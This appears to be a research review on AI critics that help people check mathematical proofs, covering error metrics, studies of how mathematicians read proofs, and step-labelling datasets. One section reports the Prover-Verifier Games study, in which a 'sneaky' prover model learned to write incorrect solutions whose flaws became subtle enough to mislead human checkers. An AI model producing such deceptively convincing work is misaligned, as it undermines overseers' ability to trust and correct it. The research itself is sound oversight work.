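# AI critics as an aid to people checking long mathematical derivations

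## What a critic gives to a person checking a derivation

A derivation is a chain of mathematical steps meant to establish a result. It can be a half-page worked solution or a hundred-page research proof. The checker is the person who has to accept or reject the derivation, and they ask whether each step follows from what comes before. A single bad step can invalidate the result, and it usually looks much like the steps around it. A critic is a large language model that comments on the steps of a derivation written by a person or another model. A checker is assisted if they have a critic's comments and unaided if they don't.

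People check derivations in several settings. Companies that train models on mathematics hire annotators to mark the steps of model-written solutions as right or wrong, then train on the marks. Authors check their own proofs before submission, sometimes with AI audits, although *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) treats a passed audit as a reason to check further, never as proof. Referees check proofs for journals, but they can't always reach a conclusion. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees at *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, and could not certify all of it. The number of proofs to check has since grown quickly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints, with most of their content produced by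 a model. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error and revised 14 others.

An AI critic reads a derivation in its ordinary written form, and it can be mistaken both when it finds an error and when it finds none. A proof assistant such as Lean instead requires someone to write the proof as code, and a small program then checks every step against the rules of logic. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a proof that passes without unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checking program is wrong.

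Formal checking can settle cases that no reader could. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Most proofs have no formal version. Even in OpenAI's October release, only about 42% of the main results came with one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Where a Lean version exists, a person still has to confirm that the encoded statement means what the paper's theorem means, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*.

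### Verdict, location, critique and correction

A critic should help because confirming an error is a different task from finding one. A checker looking for an error has to search the whole text for a fault of any kind, while a checker confirming an error that someone has pointed out only has to examine one place. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on a model in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had gpt-oss-120b judge whole research-level proofs and then judge single proposed errors in such proofs. On a standard measure of how well a score separates good cases from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model got 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on single errors. People may gain more or less than the model did, and much depends on what the critic gives them.

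At a minimum, a critic gives a verdict, such as "incorrect". If the verdict is right, the checker knows that there is an error but still has to search the whole derivation for it. A location ("step 7 is wrong") narrows the search to one step. The checker still has to work out what is wrong with that step, and if it looks fine, they disagree with the critic but have no argument to test.

A critique is the critic's written explanation of what is wrong, or of why a step holds. It gives the checker an argument to test. This is quickest to do when the critique contains a counterexample, because substituting numbers takes seconds. A proposed correction goes further, and the checker then has to verify that the replacement step is true, that the later steps still follow from it, and that the repaired derivation still establishes the original result rather than a weaker one.

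Many critics return several of these together. The critic trained in *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes a critique and a judgement for each step in turn, stops at the first step it judges wrong, and gives that step's number.

An example from the same paper shows how much a critique can leave for the checker to do. The problem asks for the least perfect square that is a sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the integers x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, sets their sum 4x + 12 equal to y², and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. A general-purpose model restated this step and marked it correct. The trained critic set y = 2k, obtained x = k² − 3, and concluded that y only has to be even and that the step's conclusion was therefore too strong.

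Yang and colleagues present the longer critique as the better one, and it does give a reader far more to work with, but it leaves out the condition that x is even. Since x is even, k² = x + 3 is odd, so k is odd, and y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both multiples of 4. The claim in the solution is therefore true, but the solution gives no argument for it. A checker would learn this only by redoing the algebra at the place where the critique points.

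### A worked example

The distinction between a false step and an unsupported one runs through everything that follows, and two inequalities are enough to show it.

The step "x² ≥ 4x, so x ≥ 4" is an error, because x = −1 satisfies the first inequality (1 ≥ −4) but not the second. The step "x² ≤ 4x, so x ≤ 4" is a gap, a step whose justification is missing though its conclusion may be true. Here the writer has divided both sides by x, which preserves the inequality only when x is positive, and has not addressed x ≤ 0. The conclusion is still true, because any x that is zero or negative is below 4.

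Suppose a student claims that if x² ≤ 4x and y² ≥ 4y, then (x − 4)² ≤ (y − 4)². The student gives a derivation in five steps, and a critic comments on them.

| Step | Derivation | Status | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divide x² ≤ 4x by x, which gives x ≤ 4. | Gap | Flag: the division needs x > 0 |
| 2 | Squares are never negative, so 4x ≥ x² ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0. | Sound | Flag: x could be negative, for instance x = −1 |
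| 3 | Divide y² ≥ 4y by y, which gives y ≥ 4. | Error | Flag: y = −1 satisfies y² ≥ 4y |
| 4 | Therefore x ≤ 4 ≤ y. | Sound | No flag |
| 5 | Subtract 4 and square, which gives (x − 4)² ≤ (y − 4)². | Error | No flag |

A flag is a claim by the critic that a particular step has a problem. The flag on step 3 is useful because the checker can substitute y = −1, see that it works, and so find the first error, which is the earliest step that does not follow from what comes before it. Step 4 is also false because it relies on step 3, but it counts as sound because it follows validly from step 3.

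The flag on step 2 is a false alarm, which means a flag on a sound step. It offers x = −1, the same number as the good flag, as a counterexample, but x = −1 does not satisfy x² ≤ 4x, since 1 is greater than −4. A checker who makes the substitution will see this and dismiss the flag. Taking the critic's word for it instead would be over-trust, which means accepting the critic's judgement where one's own checking would have shown it wrong. Human-factors researchers call this automation bias.

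Step 5 is a miss, a real error that the critic doesn't report, and the critic makes it easier for the checker to miss it too. Suppose the critic proposes correcting step 3 by assuming that y is positive. Step 3 then holds, and the derivation looks correct. But x = 0 and y = 4 satisfy all the conditions and turn the final line into 16 ≤ 0, so a checker who stops after the repair accepts a false result.

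Precision is the share of flags that point to real problems. Here two of the three flags do, those on steps 1 and 3. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic flags, here one of two. Both numbers depend on how strictly one reads the derivation. If only false inferences count as problems, the flag on step 1 becomes a false alarm and precision falls to one in three, even though the critic's output is the same.

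Researchers draw this line in different places. Under the proof review instructions in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on research conjectures, a proof is invalid if it contains an unjustified substantive step or omits a necessary case. Nie and colleagues sort proposed errors into substantial errors that invalidate the solution, minor errors that do not, and hallucinated errors that do not exist. Sienicki and Sienicki, who examined the review record of ten OpenAI proofs, distinguish between a confirmed error, an unresolved gap, and an "expository omission" that a reader can fill without changing the claim. They use another label for steps that nobody has checked deeply enough to judge. The division in step 1 is an expository omission under their scheme. A result about precision is hard to interpret without knowing which of these rules the researchers applied.

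False alarms on research proofs can take more than a substitution to clear up. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an early audit that reported a reversed condition in one of the ten proofs. The objection was mathematically sound for the formula in the extracted text, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, so the probability of failure appeared as the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the claim after looking at the typeset page.

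The remaining term, base rate, is the share of derivations in a batch that contain an error. If the student's attempt is in a batch with nine correct ones, the base rate is 10%. In a batch of model-written attempts at open problems, it may be above 90%. The same critic can look reliable on one batch and tiresome on the other, because false alarms make up a larger share of its flags when there are fewer errors to find.

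### What a study should report

Overall accuracy, the share of derivations that checkers judge rightly, mixes two abilities in a proportion that the base rate sets. With base rate b,

overall accuracy = b × (accuracy on wrong derivations) + (1 − b) × (accuracy on correct derivations).

Suppose a critic raises checkers' accuracy on wrong derivations from 40% to 60% but lowers their accuracy on correct ones from 95% to 90%, because some of them accept its false alarms. If half the batch is faulty, overall accuracy rises from 67.5% to 75%. If a tenth of the batch is faulty, it falls from 89.5% to 87%. Since the same change in the checkers can raise or lower overall accuracy, a study should report accuracy on correct and wrong derivations separately. Nie and colleagues make a related point about filters for scientific discovery, where valid solutions are so rare that a program could reject every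 candidate and still score high accuracy.

A third outcome is whether the checker finds the faulty step. Someone who rejects the student's derivation because of step 2 reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, but the verdict still counts as fully correct in the accuracy figures. An author who receives that report will successfully defend step 2 and leave steps 3 and 5 unchanged.

The fourth is time, since it takes time to read critiques and dismiss each false alarm. Time also needs to be split between correct and wrong derivations, because a checker has to read a correct derivation to the end but can stop at the first error in a wrong one.

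Estimates of saved effort often come from calculation. If a fraction p of candidates is valid, and a filter rejects a fraction r of the invalid ones and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the valid ones, then the number of candidates an expert must read for each valid one that gets through is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

On Putnam competition problems, with f held to 5%, Nie and colleagues rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions by having a model vote 16 times on each whole solution. Their own method, which proposes specific errors and then tests each one, rejected 70.4%. If one candidate in ten were valid, the formula would give about 6.8 readings per valid solution with voting and 3.8 with the new method. These are best cases, since the researchers set the rejection thresholds on the same problems they report. The figures also count candidates rather than an expert's time, and they apply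 to a critic that filters candidates before the expert sees them. They don't measure how fast or how well a person reads with the critiques in view.

### Supervising models whose work is hard to check

Critics matter beyond mathematics because developers train language models partly on human judgements of their answers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that if people cannot see the flaws in difficult work, training rewards answers that look good to them but contain errors they systematically overlook. Mathematical proofs already come close to this situation. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, the company says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians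 used to give themselves away by writing badly, but that AI "has broken that signal". If critics let people judge work that they could not judge alone, human supervision can keep up with stronger models for longer. But if people simply adopt the critic's judgement, a second model is doing the supervising. Mathematics is a good place to find out which of these happens, because experts or a formal check can often establish afterwards who was right. The first experiments used an easier task. OpenAI's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, which took them about ten minutes and which the company did not consider difficult.

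## How people check derivations without help

An AI critic helps only where a person checking alone would have missed an error or taken longer to find it, so its value depends on how well people check without help. Most of the evidence on unaided checking comes from mathematics education researchers, who have watched mathematicians and undergraduates read short proofs, often of fewer than a dozen lines.

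### How mathematicians test a step

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) met individually with eight research mathematicians, who thought aloud as they judged whether eight arguments in number theory were valid. None of them specialised in that field. The first four arguments all claimed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3, and Weber presented them as student work. The other four were harder, and he presented them as submissions to an expository journal.

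Seven of the eight participants began with the structure, working out which kind of proof the writer was attempting, such as contradiction or cases, and whether the opening assumptions suited it. Sometimes this was enough to reject an argument. One student argument assumes its conclusion by setting n = 3m near the start, and a participant rejected it on reaching that line.

The participants then went line by line. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a participant read a claim that could be right or wrong. On 122 of them, just over half, the participant accepted the claim at once and without comment. Participants rejected 20 claims and could not decide on six. In the remaining 77 cases, they doubted the claim at first and then convinced themselves it was right. They did this with a short written or spoken proof in only 15 cases, an informal reason in 33, and examples in 19. The other ten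 cases fitted no category.

The use of examples is surprising, since no mathematician would accept a theorem on that basis. One participant doubted that every natural number is a power of 2 times an odd number, tried seven small numbers, and moved on. The same person tried only a = 2 before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. Both claims are true. Weber suggests that the participants may have wanted high confidence in a step rather than certainty, or may have seen how to turn the examples into a proof.

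Testing a claim on a few numbers can miss an error, though. One flawed argument in these experiments contains the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. A checker who tries 5, 13 or 17 will find nothing wrong, but the claim is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

### Whether they skim first

In a large survey that Mejía-Ramos and Weber published in 2014, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tested this claim by recording the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs on a screen, with no time limit. Someone who skims should reach the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at it halfway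 through their reading time, and the undergraduates two-thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it, but her eye movements did not show this.

Readers may have no reason to skim six short proofs, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked mathematicians as they read whole research papers. They again found no evidence of skimming. Weber's participants may simply have recognised the type of proof from its opening lines.

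In the first eye-tracking experiment, the mathematicians went back to earlier lines more often than the undergraduates did. They moved between lines about 79 times per proof, against 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for reasons the writer had left out. To test this, they sorted the transitions between lines in one nine-line proof into those where the reader has to supply a justification and those where the next line needs none, such as a definition. They then counted how often each reader went from a line to the one before and back again. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a justification was missing than where none was needed, and the undergraduates 5.0 more times. This pattern fits the explanation, although eye movements don't show why someone looked back.

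Telling people to check a proof may not change how they read it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked some readers to judge proofs and others to understand them. They found negligible differences in where the two groups looked and for how long.

### Outright errors and disputed gaps

The votes in Inglis and Alcock's first experiment are the closest thing here to a baseline for unaided accuracy. The first four arguments in that experiment are the same "student" arguments that Weber used.

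| Argument | Point at issue | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Undergraduates accepting (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If 3 divides n², then 3 divides n | Replaces n² by (3n + 1)², so n stands for two numbers | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Same theorem, by contradiction | Covers both cases, but in awkward prose | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Same theorem, directly | Goes from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" with no reason | 5 | 4 |
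| 4. Same theorem, directly | Assumes n = 3m, which is the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x is ln x + c | Relies on unstated facts about e and limits | 6 | 11 |
| 6. There are infinitely many primes 4k + 1 | Contains the false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them in all 36 of their judgements, while the undergraduates rejected them in 26 of 54 (48%), about the rate expected from guessing. Both groups took roughly two minutes per proof, but the undergraduates spent 55% of their looking time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians therefore spent a larger share of their time on the words, where a proof's logic usually appears.

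More time might not have helped the undergraduates. Alcock, Kilbey and Inglis (2015), in *How do undergraduates read mathematical texts?*, found that students who read for longer did not score better on a comprehension test, although understanding a text is a different task from finding an error in it.

Counting correct verdicts may overstate how well undergraduates check proofs, because some reject a flawed proof without a valid reason. Weber recounts an earlier experiment in which he and Alcock gave 13 mathematics undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis. Six (46%) rejected it, but only two (15%) did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

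The mathematicians split almost evenly on arguments 2, 3 and 5, and argument 3 shows why. The step from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" is correct because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The writer doesn't mention this, but the step depends on it. With 4 in place of 3, the same two lines would be wrong (4 divides 6·6 = 36 but not 6). All eight of Weber's participants saw how to fill the gap, but five still called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one declined to judge without knowing which theorems the student's class had already proved.

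If a critic flagged that jump, seven of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians would consider the flag correct and the other five would consider it a false alarm.

With so few people, the splits could have been accidents in which some readers noticed a problem that others overlooked. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*) asked 109 research mathematicians to evaluate one undergraduate calculus argument and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most kept their verdict. Many more should have changed their minds if they had just overlooked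 the problem, so the disagreement seems to be about how much a proof may leave out.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement when they showed 94 mathematicians five arguments of different kinds. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), over 98% accepted each of two standard textbook proofs and over 98% rejected an argument based only on empirical evidence, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one.

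The results are compatible because mathematicians agree about conventional proofs with their reasons written out and about short arguments with a plainly false step, but disagree about gaps and unusual methods. In an experiment on outright errors in short proofs, an AI critic could therefore barely improve an expert's accuracy, though it might still save the expert time. It could improve an undergraduate's accuracy far more.

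### Trust in authors and journals

Outside experiments, people don't check every step of everything they read. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's. Some said they would assume an odd step in a colleague's proof was probably right and work to see why, but would assume one in a student's proof was wrong. One participant added that anyone who gave students the same benefit of the doubt would never finish grading. Another usually skips the proofs in journal papers if the result seems convincing.

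Dreher and Heinze (2018) describe a survey in which mathematicians said they frequently accept a theorem if its proof appeared long ago and nobody has contradicted it since. Full professors relied on journals less than doctoral students and postdocs did. Dreher and Heinze suggest that professors have seen more refereeing and know it can be less trustworthy than it looks.

Referees are supposed to check proofs, but in Mejía-Ramos and Weber's survey, large majorities said they also skim when refereeing. These are self-reports, and the eye-tracking results give reason not to take such reports literally. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals, writes that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes, and that checking whether an argument amounts to a proof is surprisingly difficult.

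Presenting a proof to an audience does not replace having someone read it closely. Harvard Gazette's *What it takes to solve math's toughest problems* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg and two co-authors posted a paper in 2012, gave seminars on it and had a good reception. In 2013 a colleague pointed out a problem with its conclusion. They spent weeks looking for a repair, found no easy one, and retracted the paper. The flaw in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem also went unnoticed during a celebrated series of lectures in 1993, according to Live Science. A reviewer later found it, and Wiles took another year to fix it.

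### Why length makes checking harder

A longer derivation gives its author more chances to make a mistake and the checker more chances to miss one. Suppose one step in 200 is wrong and a checker catches four errors in five, however long the derivation is. The chance that the checker misses at least one error is about 1% for a ten-step derivation and 18% for a 200-step one.

A checker is unlikely to stay as careful with a longer derivation, because the time available rarely grows in proportion to the length. Weber allowed 45 minutes for his four harder arguments, and five of his eight participants got through only two. The first argument was a correct proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, and four of the eight could not decide whether one of its steps was valid. A checker with 200 such steps to read has to accept many of them because they look right.

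A checker also has to remember what the writer assumed earlier, which is easy to forget even over a few lines, as one of Weber's participants showed. The proof had fixed n as a number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and had noted that such an n is never a perfect square. It then claimed that one can add up the divisors of n in pairs, d with n/d, taking each d below √n. The participant tested this on n = 8, which doesn't satisfy the assumption. The test worked, since (1 + 8) + (2 + 4) = 15 is the sum of the divisors of 8. With n = 9, however, the pairs would have given 1 + 9 = 10 and the divisors 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, so a correct step would have looked false. The assumption here was only a line or two above the claim, but in a long proof it may be twenty pages back.

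Some errors aren't in any one line. If argument 2 had covered n = 3k + 1 but left out n = 3k + 2, every calculation would still be right, but the proof would be incomplete. Checking each line separately can also miss a conflict between two distant lines. A nine-line proof has 36 pairs of lines to compare, and a hundred-line proof has 4,950. Readers in the first eye-tracking experiment mostly compared neighbouring lines. On the nine-line proof, only three of the possible jumps between non-neighbouring lines happened more than once per reader on average.

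Different people may check different parts of a very long paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that in some papers with 20 authors, each author understands their own part and nobody understands the whole.

### Solutions written by models

How a solution was produced also affects how well people can judge it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Models of the GPT-4 family wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and people marked them as correct or incorrect under a time limit.

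Researchers first rewarded a model only for reaching the right final answer. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became very unlike human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to evaluate.

The researchers then trained two models against each other. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, was told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. After each round, the verifier trained again on solutions from earlier rounds, so the prover had to produce more convincing solutions in either role.

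As training went on, people became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones. GPT-4, grading the sneaky solutions step by step, rated a growing share of their steps as correct, which suggests that the flaws were becoming subtler. Kirchner and colleagues had trained the prover only against a small model and gave it no information about human readers, and they were surprised that the effect carried over to people. However, the prover that wrote the helpful solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained for correct answers alone.

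The task is far from proof checking, because the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A solution that reached the right number through a bad step still passed, and a proof has no final number to compare. Even so, the experiment shows that the same people, working unaided, were more or less accurate depending on what the writer's training had rewarded. A baseline measured on human proofs, or on an older model's solutions, may therefore be wrong for the derivations that a critic is now supposed to help people check.

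### Writing quality as a signal

Bad writing used to be a useful sign of bad mathematics. An experienced reader could often tell within a page, before checking any step, that a paper was not worth a week's work. Terence Tao thinks AI has made this sign unreliable. He told Live Science that language models "will always look convincing", and he warned that people may accept their arguments because they look rigorous.

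Without this signal, readers also lack the cue that Weber's participants used to decide how to handle an odd step. A model's proof reads like a colleague's, so a checker may assume the step is right and look for the reason. If the step is wrong, they can spend an hour trying to justify it, or convince themselves it is right with an example or two. If they instead treat the proof like a student's and reject whatever looks strange, they will throw out correct but unfamiliar arguments.

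## How step-by-step correctness labels are made

To test whether a critic helps people check derivations, researchers need derivations with known errors. They usually pay people to read solutions and record where each one goes wrong. Developers also train critics on these records, so mistakes in the labels can affect both how a critic behaves and how accurate it appears. Competent readers disagree about gaps in a derivation, so a label also depends on the rules the labeller followed.

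### Where one step ends

Before a labeller can mark steps, someone has to decide where each one begins and ends. If a step is a long paragraph, marking it as wrong does little to locate the error, and a step of half a sentence may not contain a claim to judge.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) trained the model that wrote its solutions to start a new line for each step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) collected solutions from 12 models that divided their text inconsistently, so it removed all the line breaks and had another model insert new ones at logical points. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) told models to tag each step as they wrote, then dropped solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) avoided dividing proofs into steps by asking judges for one verdict on each whole proof,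 though they could also comment on single sentences.

The solutions with step labels are short by the standards of research mathematics. They average between five and nine steps in each part of ProcessBench and about nine in Hard2Verify. People may not be able to label a 200-step derivation equally well.

### Steps after an error, and gaps

Once a derivation has gone wrong, researchers have to decide how to label the steps that build on the mistake. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators only for the first error because they consider the correctness of those later steps debatable. In their example, a solution calculates x = 2 where x should be 3, then does valid algebra with the wrong value. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark every step that depends on an error as wrong. If a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong under this rule, even though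 the second addition is right. *AutoPRM* (2024) labels every step after the first significant error as incorrect, whether or not it depends on the error.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and proposes two axioms: the final answer is correct if every step is correct, and incorrect if any step is incorrect. This makes training easier because a program can check final answers, but human labellers find solutions that break the second axiom. Zheng and colleagues report that, among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained errors for grade-school problems and 51.8% did for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. This can happen when two mistakes cancel out or when a model guesses a formula that happens to be right. The axioms also can't apply to proofs, which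 have no final answer to compare.

Gaps in justification are even harder to label. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a critic on labels derived from the proof assistant Lean, marks the first unjustified step, even if the step is true.

The student's derivation about x and y, discussed earlier, would be labelled differently under each rule. Annotators following the ProcessBench rule would probably accept the gap in step 1 and mark step 3 as the first error. Under the LeanPRM rule, the first error is step 1. Annotators following the Hard2Verify rules would mark steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 wrong and only step 2 right. A critic that flags step 1 would therefore be scored as correct in one dataset and as raising a false alarm in another.

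*LeanPRM* attributes most of its critic's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference. Across three versions saved during training, the number of flags placed before the labelled step rose from 158 to 236 to 379, as expected if the critic was learning a stricter rule. However, only the last two versions shared training data, and nobody has yet checked how many of the early flags point to real gaps.

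### Who labelled, and what they could see

All four of the main human-labelled datasets consist of solutions written by models.

| Dataset | Labellers | What they labelled | What else they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (2023) | People who passed a screening test | About 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions | The correct final answer |
| ProcessBench (2024) | People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics | The first error, if any, in 3,400 solutions | The correct answer and a reference solution |
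| Open Proof Corpus (2025) | 13 former olympiad contestants or national finalists | 5,062 whole proofs | A reference solution where one existed, and later a critic's list of possible issues |
| Hard2Verify (2025) | 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree | 1,860 steps in 200 solutions | A reference solution, plus the internet, mathematical software and language models |

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected the PRM800K dataset to train a model that scores each step of a solution. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers produced 1,085,590 labels, and the researchers dropped about a quarter of them because they came from quality-control questions or the labeller couldn't complete the task.

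Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. In the main phase, which supplied about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The marks cover more than correctness. According to the paper's summary of the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress, and any other step is negative. A correct calculation that is hard to verify is therefore negative. Elsewhere, the researchers describe neutral as a mark for ambiguous steps, such as a poor idea that is technically valid. A critic trained on these labels may flag a correct step because it is unhelpful or hard to follow.

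The researchers withheld reference solutions so that labellers wouldn't favour one route to the answer. They showed labellers the final answer, and in the main phase they mostly chose solutions that their scoring model rated highly but that had the wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase reached the correct answer. Labellers therefore usually knew there was an error before they started looking, unlike a person checking a new proof.

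To qualify, a labeller had to match the researchers' own marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers mixed further test questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far. These checks set a minimum level of agreement with a fixed answer key, so they don't show how often two labellers would agree.

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba recruited experts to label ProcessBench and required them to pass an exam. The experts still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which slowed the work and made the labels worse, so the researchers gave them reference solutions and told them to keep verifying each step.

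Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. They discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the correct grade-school solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. Agreement is harder to reach on a faulty solution because annotators must name the same step as well as give the same verdict.

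Across the whole benchmark, the first three annotators all agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept, or about 46% if the discarded ones are counted. Agreement was this low even though the annotators were experts, had a reference solution, and were checking solutions that usually had fewer than ten steps.

Discarding solutions also removes only some of the disputes. If annotators are split between two answers, at least three of five votes always match, so the solution stays in the benchmark with the majority label. For example, seven of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians rejected the step from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n", and five accepted it. If ProcessBench annotators divided in the same proportion, the majority label would be "no error" about 35% of the time and an error label otherwise. A critic could then lose a point because of which annotators were available.

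### The 2025 proof datasets

Dekoninck and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, had judges mark over 5,000 competition proofs in four weeks. To work at that speed, the judges used a tolerant standard that counted a proof as correct if it would earn at least five of seven points in an olympiad. They could accept a proof with a small, easily fixed calculation mistake or a missing edge case that was easy to prove. They had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious. A critic that correctly flagged a small mistake in an accepted proof would therefore contradict the label.

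A second judge graded about 10% of the proofs, and the two verdicts agreed 90.4% of the time. If both judges make mistakes equally often and independently, their error rate p satisfies

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p of about 5%. Most disagreements turned out to come from an error that one judge had overlooked. If all of them did, then, since about 57% of the proofs are flawed, each judge would be missing about 9% of the flawed proofs and making almost no mistakes on the correct ones.

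Label errors also limit how accurate a critic can appear. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a critic that never made a mistake would match only about 95% of them, and one that scored higher would have to be repeating some of the judges' mistakes. In a test on 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues compare this with the 90.4% agreement between judges to argue that models judge proofs as well as people do.

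Pandit and colleagues, at Salesforce, instead told annotators to record every error, however minor. The problems come from recent olympiads, and most require a proof or another open-ended answer. Annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review it, and a single solution could take up to four hours. The work took over 500 hours in total, or roughly 16 minutes per step.

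The instructions include a rule for errors, such as a missing case, that don't appear on any particular line. If a proof as a whole leaves out a case, annotators mark its last step as incorrect. If only an intermediate result leaves out a case, they mark the step that states that result. A critic might instead point to the place where the writer divided the problem into cases and explain which one is missing. This tells a checker what they need to know, but according to the label, the critic has named the wrong step.

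After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of review, in which reviewers checked the existing annotations. Pandit and colleagues call these rounds independent agreement checks, but a reviewer who reads a confident note that step 6 is correct may examine it less closely than someone who starts from the solution alone.

By 2026, researchers were also trying to get labels from Lean. *LeanPRM* pairs each written step with a line of Lean code and labels the step correct if Lean accepts the line. This removes disagreement between labellers but makes the label depend on how the step is translated into Lean. In one of the paper's examples, a step uses the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. Lean rejects the code because it refers to this fact in a form that the installed version of Lean's library doesn't support, and the system records a misapplied theorem. The step is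 correct, so a critic trained on this label would be learning to raise a false alarm.

### The right step for the wrong reason

Benchmarks usually give a critic credit for naming the labelled step. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) read critiques that had named the right step and found that some had not identified the error in it. In a problem about counting handshakes, the critic flagged step 2, as the human annotator had, but got the graph theory wrong and gave a corrected answer of 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a problem about summing a geometric series, it flagged the right step but missed what was wrong with it and arrived at an incorrect total of 2047/2048.

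A critique that flags the right step but explains the error wrongly may be worse for a person checking a derivation than the step number alone. If the explanation makes no sense, the checker may dismiss the flag and accept a faulty step. If it sounds plausible, they may reject the step for a bad reason and then replace it with something false. A benchmark that compares only step numbers counts the critique as a success in both cases.

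Critics can also judge a solution wrong without finding an error in it. When Tang and colleagues gave a model a reference solution and asked it to criticise another solution, it often approved all the intermediate steps, then marked the last one wrong because its answer differed from the reference. Human labellers who can see the reference answer could do the same.

The researchers therefore required a critic to name the wrong step and supply a correction that leads to a valid solution. This removes cases like the handshake problem, but a critic that can solve a problem on its own might write a good correction without understanding what the original writer did wrong.

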